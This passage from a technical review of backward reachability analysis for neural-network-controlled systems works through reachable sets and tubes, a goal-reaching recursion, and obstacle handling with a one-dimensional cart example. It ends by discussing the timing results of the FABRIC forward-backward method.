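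With nonlinear dynamics, each extra step adds a copy of the network and the dynamics to a mixed-integer program, which can make the program much slower to solve. Rober and colleagues compromise by solving a multi-step program after every third one-step computation. In their test, the multi-step sets were tighter, although all the bounds loosened over time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular. Akinwande and colleagues suggest running the concrete analysis first and using its boxes as the domains for the symbolic analysis. This keeps the guarantee because each box contains every state the run could be in at that step.

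A real disturbance also shrinks must-reach sets, even when they are computed exactly. If the push on the cart can be as large as 0.2 in either direction, the exact must-reach set for one step is [0.9, 1.1]. For two steps it is empty, because the possible next states span an interval of length 0.4, which is too long to fit inside [0.9, 1.1].

### At exactly step t, or within t steps

The sets so far describe where the system is after exactly t steps, so a starting state can lie outside the two-step set and still lead to the obstacle after one step. The 2017 overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* notes that safety analysis concerns whether the system *ever* enters the unsafe states. Safety analysis therefore needs the backward reachable tube, which contains the states that reach the target at any time up to the horizon.

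For avoidance, the tube is the union of the may-reach sets for every step. If some disturbance drives the system into T within t steps, the system is in T at some step s, so its starting state is in the may-reach set for exactly s steps. With a push of at most 0.1, the cart's may-reach sets for zero, one and two steps are [0.25, 0.75], [0.3, 1.7] and [0.4, 2]. Their union, [0.25, 2], contains every start from which the cart may hit the obstacle within two steps. If the engineer has only outer sets, their union is an outer set of the tube.

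The union of the must-reach sets is valid for reaching a goal, but it misses some states. With the same push, the must-reach sets for zero, one and two steps are [0.25, 0.75], [0.7, 1.3] and [1.6, 2], so the union is [0.25, 1.3] and [1.6, 2]. It leaves out 1.45, although the cart always enters T within two steps from there. The first move takes the cart to between 0.625 and 0.825. If it lands at 0.75 or below, it is already in T. Otherwise, the second move takes it to between 0.275 and 0.5125, which is inside T. The union misses 1.45 because each must-reach set contains only states from which the cart is in T after a fixed number of steps whatever the push, and from 1.45 the number of steps depends on the push.

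Mitchell's minimal sets, which require every control to lead into the target, have the same gap. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* proves that the union of these exact-time sets lies inside the tube. It also claims that the two are equal if none of the exact-time sets is empty, but this condition is not sufficient. Take Mitchell's point, which moves left at a speed between 1 and 3, and let the target be [−1, 0] together with all positions from 100 upwards. No exact-time set is empty, because a point that starts far enough to the right is still above 100 at that time. A point that starts at 0.8 enters [−1, 0] within 0.8 time units at every speed, so it is in the tube. At speed 3, however, it leaves after 0.6 units, while at speed 1 it enters only after 0.8. There is therefore no single time at which it is inside at all speeds, and it is in none of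 the exact-time sets. The proof fails because it treats one control that leads into the target as if every control did.

Because of this gap, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* computes the tube directly. It fixes one control signal, finds all the states from which some disturbance leads into the target during the interval, and repeats this for other signals. A state from which no control avoids the target is in all of these sets, so intersecting any number of them gives an outer set. For Mitchell's point with the target [−1, 0] and a horizon of one time unit, speed 3 gives [−1, 3] and speed 1 gives [−1, 1]. Their intersection, [−1, 1], is the exact tube, while the exact-time sets cover only [−1, 0.5].

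### A recursion for reaching the goal

For a fixed network, the engineer can recover the missing states by adding the goal at every step back:

W₀ = T

W_k = T ∪ { x in D : next(x) ⊆ W_{k−1} }

A state belongs to W_k if it is already in the goal T, or if every possible next state belongs to W_{k−1}. By induction, W_k contains exactly the states in D from which the system is guaranteed to enter T within k steps, as long as it stays in D until then. For the cart with a push of at most 0.1, W₁ is [0.25, 1.3]. The next states from x lie between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, so they all fall inside W₁ when x is between 0.7 and 2.4. Restricting this range of x to the domain and adding T gives W₂ = [0.25, 2].

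The recursion still works with an inner set in place of each set of predecessors, since a union of inner sets is an inner set. But the test must check whether the next states lie in the whole union. From 1.45, the next states form the interval [0.625, 0.825], which lies in the union of T = [0.25, 0.75] and [0.7, 1.3] but in neither set alone. With several state variables, such a union is seldom a box, so this test is harder than checking one box against another. BURNS uses a mixed-integer program for a similar test.

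Loose bounds can undo the benefit. With the straight lines over [−2, 2], the one-step inner set is [1.14, 1.3], which leaves a gap between 0.75 and 1.14. From the state 1.45, the lines allow next states between 0.49 and 0.83. Those above 0.75 lie in the gap, so the test rejects 1.45.

### What the sets still do not cover

A discrete-time set describes the system only at the sampling times. Suppose the obstacle is the narrow interval [0.9, 1]. Its only predecessors in the domain are [1.8, 2], so 1.5 looks safe. But a cart starting at 1.5 drives through the obstacle before the next sample, when it is at 0.75. The engineer can prevent this by enlarging the obstacle. If the system travels at most a distance L between samples, every point on its path is within L/2 of a sample. The cart moves at most 1 per step, so enlarging the obstacle by 0.5 on each side is enough. The result is [0.4, 1.5],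 which contains 1.5. For linear systems without a network, Wetzlinger and Althoff instead enclose all the motion during each short time interval by taking the convex hull of the sets at its two ends and adding an error term.

A system that reaches the goal may not stay there. The cart halves its offset at every step, so if it starts in T = [0.25, 0.75], it leaves within two steps. The forward check of Everett and colleagues requires the last reachable set to lie in the goal, which proves that the system is in the goal at the final step but not that it stays there. To prove that it stays, the engineer can check whether a one-step inner set of the goal contains the goal. For the goal [0, 0.75] without disturbance, the one-step set is [0, 1.5], which contains the goal, so the cart never leaves once it is there.

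An inner set for the goal also does not account for obstacles on the way. From 1.9, the cart reaches T in two steps, but after one step it is at 0.95, where it would hit an obstacle occupying [0.9, 1.1]. To rule out collisions, the engineer takes the inner set for the goal and removes the outer sets for the obstacle at every step up to arrival. The cart's two-step set for the goal is [1, 2]. Removing the obstacle itself and its predecessors, [1.8, 2], leaves the states between 1.1 and 1.8, from which the cart reaches T in two steps without a collision. Unlike chaining an inner set with an outer one, this subtraction is sound, because every remaining state is certain to reach the goal and none can hit the obstacle on the way.

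If she subtracts obstacle sets for more steps than the cart needs to reach the goal, she also loses starting states from which it would hit the obstacle only after arriving. She can avoid this by removing the obstacle from T and from the predecessors at each step of the recursion. The result contains the states from which the cart is guaranteed to enter the goal before it can touch the obstacle. With a push of at most 0.1, the result after two steps is the states from 0.25 up to 0.9 and those between 1.1 and 1.6.

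### Joining forward and backward analysis

An analysis can accumulate more error as it covers more steps. The combined strategy of Akinwande and colleagues shortens both analyses by going F steps forward from X₀ and B steps backward from the target.

To certify that the system reaches the goal, the last forward set must lie inside the inner must-reach set for B steps. If the engineer instead uses an inner set from the recursion for W_B, different runs may reach the goal at different steps.

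For safety, every forward set must be disjoint from the obstacle, and the last one must also be disjoint from the outer may-reach sets for zero to B steps.

For the cart without disturbance, take X₀ = [1.7, 1.9] and compute one step forward from X₀ and one step back from T. The lines over [−2, 2] give the forward set [0.775, 0.95]. This set lies inside the exact one-step backward set [0.5, 1.5], so the cart is in T after two steps. Applying the same lines forward twice gives [0.08, 0.48], which is too wide to prove that the cart is in T. If T is an obstacle, the forward set does not touch T but overlaps the one-step outer backward set [0.5, 1.67]. The safety check therefore fails, which is correct because the cart is in T after the second step.

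Akinwande and colleagues tested this strategy, which they call FABRIC, on their three systems, using 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for Unicycle, and 8 and 2 for Attitude. All times are in seconds, and each forward-only time covers both properties.

| System and network | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 1.99 | 10.9 | 6.41 |
| TORA, medium | 2.21 | 10.1 | 6.61 |
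| TORA, large | 3.29 | 16.7 | 8.92 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

On TORA, forward analysis takes only a few seconds, so the backward part just adds time. On Unicycle, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than forward analysis alone for a single property and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for both together. On Attitude, it was about 1.7 times faster for the obstacle but 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for the goal, because an inner set needs repeated forward checks. Proving both took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as forward analysis alone.

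The totals for both properties may overstate how much computation FABRIC needs, because they probably count the forward part twice. That part is the same for the goal and the obstacle, so an engineer could run it once. On Unicycle, it covers 47 of the 50 steps.

On Unicycle, FABRIC replaces only the last three forward steps, yet it cuts the time for the small network by about 1,000 seconds. Its forward part consists of four symbolic runs of ten steps and one of seven. If the forward-only analysis ends with a full ten-step run, the saving probably comes from avoiding the last few steps of that run, which should take the longest because each step adds binary variables to the same program. Akinwande and colleagues did not test splits with less than three quarters of the steps forward, and they leave choosing the best split to future work.
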